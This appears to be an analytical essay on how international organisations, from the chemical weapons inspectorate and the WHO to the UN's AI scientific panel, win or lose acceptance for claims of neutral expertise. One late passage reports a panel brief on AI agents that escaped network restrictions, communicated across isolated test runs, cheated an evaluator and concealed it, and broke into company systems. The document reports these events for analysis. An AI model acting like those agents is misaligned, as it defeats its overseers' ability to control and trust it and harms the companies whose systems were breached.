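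Two months later a dissenting paper by Ian Henderson, an engineer at the OPCW, leaked. He had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If so, the rebels might have staged the attack. Leaked emails showed that another inspector had accused managers of distorting an early draft. Henderson addressed members of the Security Council by video in January 2020 at Russia's invitation. The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, said that both men had missed most of the investigation, including the months when the team gathered much of its evidence. The inquiry he set up looked into the breach of confidentiality and did not address the scientific disagreement.

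The new attribution team reexamined the Douma case and published its conclusions in January 2023. It had consulted outside specialists on how the cylinders fell and tested whether someone had staged the scene. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders and that the gas killed 43 people. This was a much more thorough answer to Henderson than Arias had given, but it came almost four years after the leak. If the OPCW had published the criticism with a reply in 2019, as the climate panel does with comments on its drafts, its critics would have had less reason to suspect that it was hiding something.

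The attribution team had already blamed the Syrian air force for other attacks, and in April 2021 OPCW members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. In 2024 the team blamed the armed group Islamic State for an attack in 2015, which is some evidence that it does not look only for crimes by the Syrian government. But Russia and the Syrian government rejected the findings against Syria. Members used to settle most questions by consensus, but they now often vote.

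Staff who must publish their reasoning and apply one standard of proof would find it harder than the nuclear agency's board to excuse a friendly country, as the board arguably did with South Korea. But letting staff deliver the verdict also leaves them more exposed to attack. Iran can direct much of its anger at the governments that voted against it, whereas Syria and Russia had to discredit the investigators.

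Naming the culprit did not make Syria's government disclose its remaining weapons. Disclosure became possible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let OPCW teams into the country within months and gave them documents about the old chemical programme.

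## What makes the claim hold or fail with governments and the public

Arms inspectors deal mainly with diplomats, who know the agency's procedures and often want it to survive. Through budget cuts, trade rules or travel advice, other organisations affect people who have never heard of their procedures. Michael Zürn's *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority* (2020) argues that this is why so many of these organisations have run into trouble.

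In Zürn's account, governments gave international organisations much more authority in the 1990s. Some now enforced peace settlements, and others pressed borrowers to open their markets. Until then, an organisation had mostly needed the agreement of governments, and it could justify itself by pointing to its experts and the benefits of cooperation. That was no longer enough once people noticed that an organisation was helping to decide whose subsidy to cut. They wanted to know who had made the choice and whether it was fair, and knowing an expert's qualifications doesn't settle either question. Zürn calls the technical justification "bloodless" and thinks that intrusive organisations easily overburden it. The result is politicisation, which means more open public or diplomatic dispute over what an organisation does.

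He also blames double standards. People may accept a body that gives some countries more votes than others, but officials who apply its rules unevenly look like hypocrites. The nuclear agency's board risked looking hypocritical when it treated South Korea more gently than Iran.

No single reform could satisfy all the critics, because they want different things. Rising powers, Islamic movements and some authoritarian rulers mostly complain that international bodies are biased, and they want either more influence or an end to what they regard as a tool of the West. Left-wing campaigners and populist parties in Western democracies complain about unaccountable officials, but the campaigners want to make these bodies more democratic, while the populists want to return their powers to national governments. Zürn adds that critics matter when they have the resources to mobilise, whether or not their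 reasons are good.

Robert Keohane, an American scholar of international institutions, asked whether people are actually fighting about these justifications. Zürn replied that very different groups of critics all appeal to legitimacy, so it is probably relevant. This is weak evidence, because a government that dislikes a ruling for selfish reasons will also call it unfair. Zürn also argues that fierce dispute can be a sign that international organisations have become important. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers can check the order of events. If the theory is right, authority should grow first, protest should follow, and people should then start to judge the organisation by new standards.

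### Searching newspapers and annual reports

In *Authority, politicization, and alternative justifications*, Rauh and Zürn (2019) looked for this sequence at the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which had much less authority than the other three. They scored each body's formal powers and counted reports of protest against it in more than 60 newspapers. They also collected 128,853 articles from 1992 to 2012 that mentioned any of the four. Most came from the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and Singapore's *Straits Times*, which they used to represent debate among international elites. The rest came from the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, for comparison.

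A computer program searched the sentences around each mention for phrases from three lists. The technical list covered topics such as growth, open markets and expertise. The fairness list covered poverty, debt relief, human rights and the environment, and the participation list covered transparency and equal representation. Single words produced too many false matches, such as "growth in sales", so Rauh and Zürn refined the lists by reading samples of the articles. The program also searched for the names of about 25,000 non-governmental groups.

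Protest rose sharply in 1999, when demonstrators disrupted a WTO conference in Seattle, and took years to subside. Campaign groups then appeared in more of the elite newspapers' articles, with a peak between 2003 and 2006, though never in many. The language of fairness spread to around half of the articles that contained any justification. When campaign groups appeared less often, that language also declined, and the newspapers went back to arguments about growth and efficiency.

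The statistical links run in the order the theory predicts. One standard deviation more authority went with 0.48 of a standard deviation more protest. The same step up in protest went with 0.33 more mentions of campaign groups, and a step up in those mentions with 0.51 more language about fairness and participation. Multiplying the three gives the association along the whole chain:

0.48 × 0.33 × 0.51 = 0.08

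The effect is small, and the link between authority and protest is uncertain. The four bodies' powers hardly changed during the period, so the figure mostly reflects weaker protest against NAFTA, which differed from the others in many ways, including having only three members. The pattern was less robust when Rauh and Zürn left NAFTA out. They also counted poverty relief as part of the critics' language, although it had long been one of the World Bank's official purposes. They could therefore have counted a reporter's description of the Bank's ordinary work as a judgment of the Bank by a new standard.

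Newspapers show only indirectly how organisations justify themselves. In *The rise of democratic legitimation*, Dingwerth, Schmidtke and Weise (2020) measured how far global organisations used the language of democracy to defend their authority between 1980 and 2011. Its use rose widely, though only modestly in many organisations, and it became central in some. Public visibility and protest explained most of the differences between organisations, while growth in an organisation's authority did not. Organisations that had begun to talk about democracy seldom stopped.

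The two studies agree that protest changes how people talk about an organisation, but they disagree about whether authority causes the protest. Dingwerth and colleagues have the better evidence on this question, because they compared more organisations and used the organisations' own words. This leaves Zürn's theory without a firm starting point, since something other than the amount of power governments have handed over may explain why crowds protest against one body and not another.

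Regional organisations have also moved beyond technical claims. *Agents, audiences and peers* (Lenz and Schmidtke, 2023) draws on 32,675 paragraphs from the annual reports and summit statements of 28 regional organisations from 1980 to 2019. Coders identified passages that justified an organisation as a whole and counted how many different values each organisation appealed to per year. They coded one passage from a 2007 report by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum set up to promote trade, as appealing to both prosperity and a sense of community. Organisations appealed to more values when their members held more varied beliefs, when they had to address more varied audiences, and when they overlapped with other organisations.

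Any claim an organisation makes to justify its authority gives critics a standard to judge it by. Lenz and Söderbaum (2023), in *The origins of legitimation strategies in international organizations*, give the example of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Its members said it safeguarded democracy, so when they admitted Venezuela, critics could accuse them of hypocrisy. Similarly, an organisation that claims to be neutral invites people to look for bias.

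Audiences also change their minds about what counts as sound expertise. *Legitimacy* (Zaum, 2016) describes how the UN's trade and development conference, UNCTAD, became associated in the 1960s and 1970s with more state control of the economy and more money for poor countries. Many governments approved of that programme at the time, but economic opinion shifted in the 1980s, and in 2003 a commentator called UNCTAD's Geneva headquarters "a temple of a failed faith". Zaum also warns that organisations often reform for show, copying the outward form of respected institutions to reassure powerful supporters without changing the underlying politics.

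### What people reward in experiments

Texts show what organisations claim but not whether anyone is persuaded. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested this with a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They gave people varying descriptions of an organisation's procedure (how it made decisions) and performance (what the decisions achieved). Each could be good on democratic, technical or fairness grounds. For instance, a technically good procedure draws on expertise, and a fair one treats countries impartially.

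All of these qualities raised people's belief that the organisation was legitimate. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for economic organisations and narrowest for climate bodies. This partly supports Zürn, because people rewarded expertise but did not treat it as sufficient. It also fits Liese and colleagues' suspicion that impartiality matters more to other audiences than to the ministry officials they surveyed.

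Most people know an organisation only through what others say about it. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021) surveyed almost 10,000 residents of Germany, Britain and the United States about five organisations, including the European Union, the IMF and the UN. They varied whether a message came from member governments, campaign groups or the organisation itself, whether it praised or criticised the organisation, and whether it concerned procedure or performance.

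Messages from governments and campaign groups changed opinions more than messages from the organisations did. Criticism had more effect than praise, and it made little difference whether the speaker discussed procedure or performance. *A Theory of Elite Influence and Popular Legitimacy*, a chapter in the book that followed, explains that citizens have little independent information about these bodies, so they use what prominent people say as a shortcut. A secretariat that describes itself as neutral is therefore using one of the least effective messages. It does better when a government or campaign group makes the case for it, and is most at risk when one of them criticises it.

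The clearest experiment on neutrality concerns election monitors. In their 2018 article *Who's There?*, Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather argued that foreign observers make an election more credible to local people only if those people think the observers can detect fraud and don't favour a side. They ran a nationally representative survey experiment in Tunisia around the 2014 elections, telling different people about observers from different places. Observers from the Arab League raised confidence most. Specialists elsewhere had a low opinion of the League's monitoring, but Tunisians thought its observers relatively capable and unbiased.

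An organisation can thus win public trust that its technical work doesn't justify, and better monitors may get less credit because people suspect the motives of the monitors' governments. In *Monitors and Meddlers* (2022), which adds surveys from Georgia and the United States, Bush and Prather found that people's reactions to foreign involvement also depended on which party they supported.

In all of these experiments, participants read one short text and answered straight away. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the text caused the differences in their answers, but in ordinary life they would hear the other side within hours and might forget both. A higher score for confidence in the IMF also doesn't show that anyone would accept a tax rise because the IMF recommended it, and no experiment on citizens can show what their government would do. Much of the evidence comes from rich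 Western countries, and Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, call for more work elsewhere.

In *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) found that public confidence in international organisations varies by country, by organisation and over time, but shows no general long-term decline. The louder disputes of recent years may owe more to politicians and campaigners than to a change in public opinion.

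### The World Health Organization in the pandemic

The WHO seemed well placed to keep a technical reputation, because medical specialists do much of its work and every government wants early warning of epidemics. But it depends on governments for information about outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, which governments revised after SARS, a country must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO staff can pick up rumours and press reports, but they have to ask the country to verify them, and they can't enter it without permission.

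On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about unexplained pneumonia cases. Chinese government laboratories soon decoded the genome of the virus, but the authorities withheld the sequence until a team in Shanghai published its own version on 11 January. Three days later the WHO repeated on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence that the virus was spreading between people. China confirmed that it was on 20 January. The outside experts who advise the WHO on emergencies were divided when they met that week. On 30 January the director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency and praised China's response.

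WHO officials were much less satisfied in private. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of their January meetings, in which they complained that China was not giving them enough information to judge the risk. They apparently hoped that public praise would get them more information. The Red Cross makes a similar bargain when it keeps quiet about conditions in a prison. But the WHO also had to tell every other government how dangerous the virus was, and praising the country that controlled the data made its warnings look less independent.

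President Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April 2020, said in May that China had "total control" of it, and gave notice in July that the United States would leave. A year later China also complained about the WHO. A joint team of Chinese and international scientists had visited Wuhan and called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely as the origin of the virus. Tedros said the possibility of an accident needed further investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. When the WHO proposed a second phase that would include laboratory audits, China's deputy health minister rejected the plan and said it showed "arrogance toward science".

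The WHO was probably too deferential to China in January 2020, so Washington's criticism had some merit. But by 2021 Tedros was publicly pressing China on the question that embarrassed it most, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China controlled the WHO.

The case fits only half of Zürn's theory. The WHO did face intense public dispute, and its experts could not settle it by pointing to their expertise. But the dispute arose from a disaster and the rivalry between two powerful members, not from the WHO being intrusive. Critics attacked it mainly for demanding too little of a member, and most governments had ignored its advice when it was inconvenient. In January 2020 the WHO advised against restricting travel, and within weeks dozens of countries had imposed restrictions. An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded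 in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. The panel recommended giving WHO investigators access at short notice without prior approval, but governments have not granted that power.

Some of the damage came from a technical claim the WHO made in March 2020, when it announced as a "FACT" that the virus was not airborne. Many scientists who study aerosols disagreed, and the evidence increasingly supported them. The WHO changed its guidance in stages and did not plainly use the word "airborne" until late 2021. Guidance has to change during an epidemic, but because the WHO had presented an open question as settled, the correction looked like a retreat. This affected its technical work, where its claim to authority should have been strongest.

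In a Pew Research Center survey from late April and early May 2020, 62 per cent of Democrats said the WHO had handled the coronavirus outbreak well, compared with 28 per cent of Republicans. Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment suggests that Trump's criticism of the WHO could have caused part of this gap. The survey can't show how much, because it came after his criticism and Republicans had long been more sceptical of UN bodies.

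In the summer Pew asked the same question in 14 mostly rich countries. The median share who approved of the WHO's handling was 63 per cent, but most people in South Korea and Japan disapproved, which American party politics can hardly explain. Both countries are close to China and had faced the virus early, so people there may have had their own reasons to think the WHO had been slow or too kind to Beijing.

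### When the most powerful member leaves

President Biden cancelled the American withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered it again on his first day back, in January 2025. In the order, he cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from its members' political influence. He also complained that the WHO asked the United States for far more money than it asked of China. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

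The United States also left the Paris climate agreement for a second time. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. It objected to "divisive social and cultural causes" and to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described such bodies as redundant, badly run, captured by interests opposed to America's, or a threat to American sovereignty.

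The United States' choice of which organisations to leave suggests that a technical image does not protect them from powerful members. The list of 66 included the climate panel, which takes care not to recommend policies. It also included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which publish commodity statistics and have hardly any political profile. Meanwhile, the United States kept its seat on the Security Council, the most political body of all, where it has a veto. It also stayed in the IMF, where it has enough votes to block major decisions, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the IMF had strayed into climate and social issues.

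The Associated Press reported that the administration wanted to concentrate on bodies where the United States competes with China over standards, such as those for telecommunications and shipping. Control and rivalry therefore seem to explain its choices better than the bodies' technical image does. The comparison is rough, since many technical agencies kept their American membership, and the United States loses so little by leaving a small statistical body that it may have left only to save money.

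A powerful member can also get its way without leaving. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization, which sets technical rules for ships, was about to adopt a charge on their greenhouse gas emissions. The American government threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision. The organisation's specialists had spent years on the details, but their work did not prevent the postponement.

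American attitudes to the same organisation changed with the party in power. Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in 2020 and Biden reversed it six months later, though the organisation had not changed much in between. The United States also left UNESCO under Trump in 2018 and returned under Biden in 2023. These withdrawals are a large exception to the usual pattern. Zürn cites research by Julia Morse and Keohane, who found that dissatisfied governments rarely leave an organisation and more often set up or strengthen a rival.

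The administration accused the WHO of lacking independence, which is the standard the WHO sets for itself, when it could have said that it no longer wished to pay for other countries' health. This is what Lenz and Söderbaum would expect. The WHO's claim of neutrality gave the government a respectable way to explain its decision to others, though it did not restrain the United States.

Argentina announced that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but the great majority of members stayed. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their regular dues by 20 per cent and adopted an agreement on future pandemics, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. They could not replace all the American money, so the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and dismissed many of its staff. Its technical reputation may have helped it keep its other members, though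 they also had a practical interest in hearing about the next epidemic.

### Five conditions and their exceptions

The disputes described so far suggest that five conditions make governments and the public more likely to accept an organisation's claim to be neutral and expert. None is sufficient, and it is hard to show that any is necessary. A case counts against a condition here if the organisation met it and still lost acceptance or influence, or did not meet it and kept them. The cases are mostly famous quarrels, so they do not show whether organisations that nobody argues about meet the same conditions or simply do nothing that anyone objects to.

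The condition about rival powers probably matters most when a strong government is displeased, because it gives that government a reason to put up with an unwelcome result. The other four mainly affect whether third parties believe the organisation. That belief can mean a government has more to lose by attacking the organisation, but it can't stop a government that is willing to accept the loss.

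| Condition | A case for it | A case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the results | The World Bank's managers could alter China's place in Doing Business because outsiders could not see the small judgements behind it, and the Bank had to end the series. | Nuclear inspectors were right about Iraq in 2003 and showed their evidence, but the United States invaded anyway. |
| The task is narrow | Russia and the United States both let UN scientists assess environmental damage in the Balkans in 1999. | The United States withdrew from a study group that deals only with lead and zinc. |
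| No one side controls the staff and funds | A UN inspection team that relied on experts lent by governments never returned to Iraq after reports that American spies had used it. | The United States has the most votes in the IMF, but fewer than a third of surveyed officials called the IMF biased. |
| Rival powers both gain from the service | Israel and Hamas both needed the Red Cross to carry captives across the lines. | China and the United States both benefit from warnings of epidemics, but China withheld data from the WHO and the United States left it. |
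| The organisation handles errors openly | The climate panel accepted an outside review after its mistake about Himalayan glaciers, and governments went on using its reports. | The chemical weapons inspectorate took almost four years to answer its dissenting engineer fully, but most members still backed its findings against Syria. |

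## Scientific panels on AI

Governments tried to build several of these conditions into the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) before it had published anything. Its founding document is *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a four-page resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Like the climate panel, the AI panel is an assessment body.

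### Forty members who may not recommend a policy

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Each year they must produce a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", nearly the same wording the climate panel uses. They can also issue shorter thematic briefs, but they may not cover military uses of AI.

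Many of the other rules are meant to make the panel look fair. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution bars UN employees from serving, but not employees of AI companies.

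Negotiators strengthened the wording between drafts. The draft that the UN (2025) posted in June called for "scientific assessments". By the UN (2025) draft of 17 July, negotiators had changed this to "evidence-based scientific assessments" and added a promise of "balanced geographic representation" to the opening sentence. Adding "evidence-based" had little practical effect, since a review of research has to rest on evidence anyway, but it made the claim to expertise more explicit.

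More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated by a government to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 people from 37 countries. The members later chose two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind current AI, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

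### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly still had to appoint the panel's 40 members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. About 70 governments did not vote.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer also quotes an American diplomat who said Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The diplomat complained that the UN had not been open about how it chose the panel's members.

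On Barnett and Finnemore's account, the worry makes sense even though the panel cannot recommend or impose policy, because a body that settles what counts as a dangerous AI system has some influence over what governments do about such systems. The promise not to prescribe policy did not win the vote of the United States, although the country had let the resolution pass six months earlier.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest. This was in effect Khrushchev's point that a person's position is a better guide to how they will act than a promise to be independent.

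China, which supported the panel, wanted it to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a "core issue". Britain, also a supporter, asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

### A panel without a plenary

Britain had to ask because the resolution contains no such procedures. Tony Oweke wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. He had negotiated the resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

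The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member governments, which sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel has no plenary, so its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out and administer the rules. Oweke calls this a tall order for 40 people who meet mostly online, most of whom do not know how the UN works.

Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the findings, and they largely won. Governments therefore cannot delete charts from the panel's reports, as they did with the climate panel's report in Berlin. But they also have not agreed to any of the text, so any government that dislikes a finding can say it never accepted it.

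The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council that could review the annual report and add footnotes. Negotiators did not take up this compromise, which would have dealt with the main complaint about Berlin by letting governments record an objection without removing the finding they objected to.

The AI panel's distance from governments also lets it work faster. It has to report every year, while the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment. This schedule gives outsiders less time to check the drafts, and Oweke notes that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

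Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because companies pay for much of the research on AI and four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Excluding such members would also have had a drawback, since the companies know things about their most advanced systems that nobody else does.

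### The preliminary report

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. In the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio described how the members wrote it. They divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the economy to child safety, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. They met in person once, in Madrid in April, and set up a smaller group there to make urgent editorial decisions. Ressa later said the writing took about a month and a half.

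The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes AI progress as rapid and uneven. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The panel also found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that there is growing evidence of AI systems violating their instructions.

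The members say that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that none of them necessarily endorses every point. Ressa told the Assembly that forty people who have to agree "build toward the center" and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. As a result, she said, governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

According to the UN's transcript of the launch, Guterres urged governments not to wait, while the panel's co-chairs defended its decision not to make recommendations. Guterres left the co-chairs to take questions, out of respect for the panel's independence. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the American government had just let the AI company Anthropic restore two models that it had been forced to switch off. Bengio replied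 that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and would damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not tell governments what to do.

Some of the report's statements come close to advice, such as the members' claim that sharing the benefits of AI safely "requires dedicated investments and policies". This is a claim about how to achieve a goal, and a government that does not share the goal need not take it as advice. The members do not tell any particular government what to spend or which law to pass.

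Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a stronger claim for the report than its procedure supports. He said in the UN's press release that the realities the report describes were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel's members had reviewed other people's research in a hurry. Bengio had told the Assembly in June that they might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

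### What the definition of AI leaves out

The UN's scientific panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it dropped "human-defined" and wrote of "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 keeps that phrase and describes a system as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel mentions neither objectives nor design, so after seven years the definition no longer refers to the people who build AI.

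Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues that the same habit appears throughout the report. The members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Salvaggio objects that companies strengthened this tendency by training the chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then released them. A ministry that thinks of flattery as something chatbots picked up, rather than as a result of training, may warn the public about it instead of asking the company to train differently.

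Salvaggio thinks the panel wrote this way to try to be neutral and became political as a result. He points out that climate scientists say plainly that human activity causes global warming, and nobody considers this a breach of their neutrality on policy.

He is right that the definition is a choice with consequences, like the definition of a refugee. But "erases" is too strong. He quotes the report's finding on page 38 that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". The members also say that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

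His claim that the panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour is also weaker than it looks. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they often cannot predict what a system will learn from them, and governments need to know that. A company can still be responsible for a result it did not foresee. The panel could easily make both points by adding to its definition that people design, train and release these systems.

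### Donors and undisclosed interests

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published another criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They note that the panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has not published its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. But the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and even the climate panel, which keeps them confidential, has a standing committee to review them.

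Tucker and colleagues found a similar problem in the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety tests on their own systems, but its statements about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers or people close to them. It does not explain how it corrects for this, or why it gives more space to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

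Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The critics' advice would have been easy to follow. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest only after the British newspaper Byline Times had raised them. Such ties do not show that any finding is wrong, and the panel had just published a brief very unflattering to OpenAI. However, members must disclose their interests under the resolution, but the UN does not have to publish them, so readers could not judge for themselves.

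### The brief on AI agents

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the unflattering brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers an incident that began in May 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. An agent is a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. According to the brief, these agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The news agency dpa-AFX reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

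The panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief drew on both companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The members concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. They added that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

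A story by the UN's own news service, published by Global Issues, was headlined *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel, however, says that its brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments and makes no recommendations. By that description, the brief stayed within the panel's mandate.

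In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling" and quoted one of its members, the engineer Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Lu's statement is a recommendation, though a mild one that most governments would accept.

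A less noticeable but possibly more important sentence in the press release says, citing the brief, that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security" as well as of corporate governance. Collective security is the UN's term for the joint defence of peace, which is the Security Council's responsibility. Officials widened the meaning of "security" after the Cold War, and the panel has now suggested a similar step for AI. It hedged the suggestion, but had a reason to make it, because a failure at one company had damaged another and could as easily have crossed a border. Whether that makes AI safety a security matter is a political question that the evidence from OpenAI cannot settle.

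On the day of the release, several members argued for calmer language. A reporter had asked them about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes their answers. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa rejected a choice between killer robots and no problem at all. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, which experts still dispute.

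Barral's employer benefits if people worry less about AI, but Ressa and Bengio have no such interest. Bengio is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and his position is harder to reconcile with the panel's restraint. In October, he and more than 400 other experts signed an open letter, described in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They wanted companies to keep AI models with advanced hacking skills off the internet by default and proposed an international body to set standards for containing them. In November, he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. According to CBS, he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

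Members serve in a personal capacity, so Bengio is free to say this. Experiments by Kotcher and colleagues also suggest that advocacy reduces public trust in a scientist less than the climate panel's rule implies. Governments are harder to win over, since one that wants to ignore the panel can point out that a co-chair had already made up his mind about policy. At the launch in July, Ressa at least told reporters that she was speaking for herself before she discussed what citizens could do.

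### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio was already leading the International AI Safety Report when he joined the UN panel. The British government commissioned the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union discussed the risks of the most advanced AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report has a narrower scope than the UN panel. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, and leaves out most of the benefits.

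Governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, and governments do not approve the text. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include people from universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI. The secretariat is less international. Its staff in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update published in November between the two editions, all belong to Britain's AI Security Institute or to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright.

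The International AI Safety Report records disagreement among experts. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. A minister learns more from this than from a statement every expert could accept, because it shows that experts are divided. But the report did not say how many experts held each view, so a minister could not tell whether a view belonged to a small minority or half the field.

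Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. It describes methods of managing risk and what researchers know about how well each works. Avoiding recommendations has not secured every government's support. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States did not, although it had backed the first edition, which experts prepared while Biden was president. Neither edition recommended policies, so the change of government in Washington is a better explanation than anything in the text.

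Other governments still took part in public. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session on the report that month, where Bengio appeared with Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio said the main change since the first edition was the rapid rise of autonomous agents.

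Bengio leads one of the assessments and co-chairs the other, and at least one other member of the UN panel, the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf, also contributed to the November update. A government that finds the same warning in both assessments should therefore not count it as two separate confirmations.

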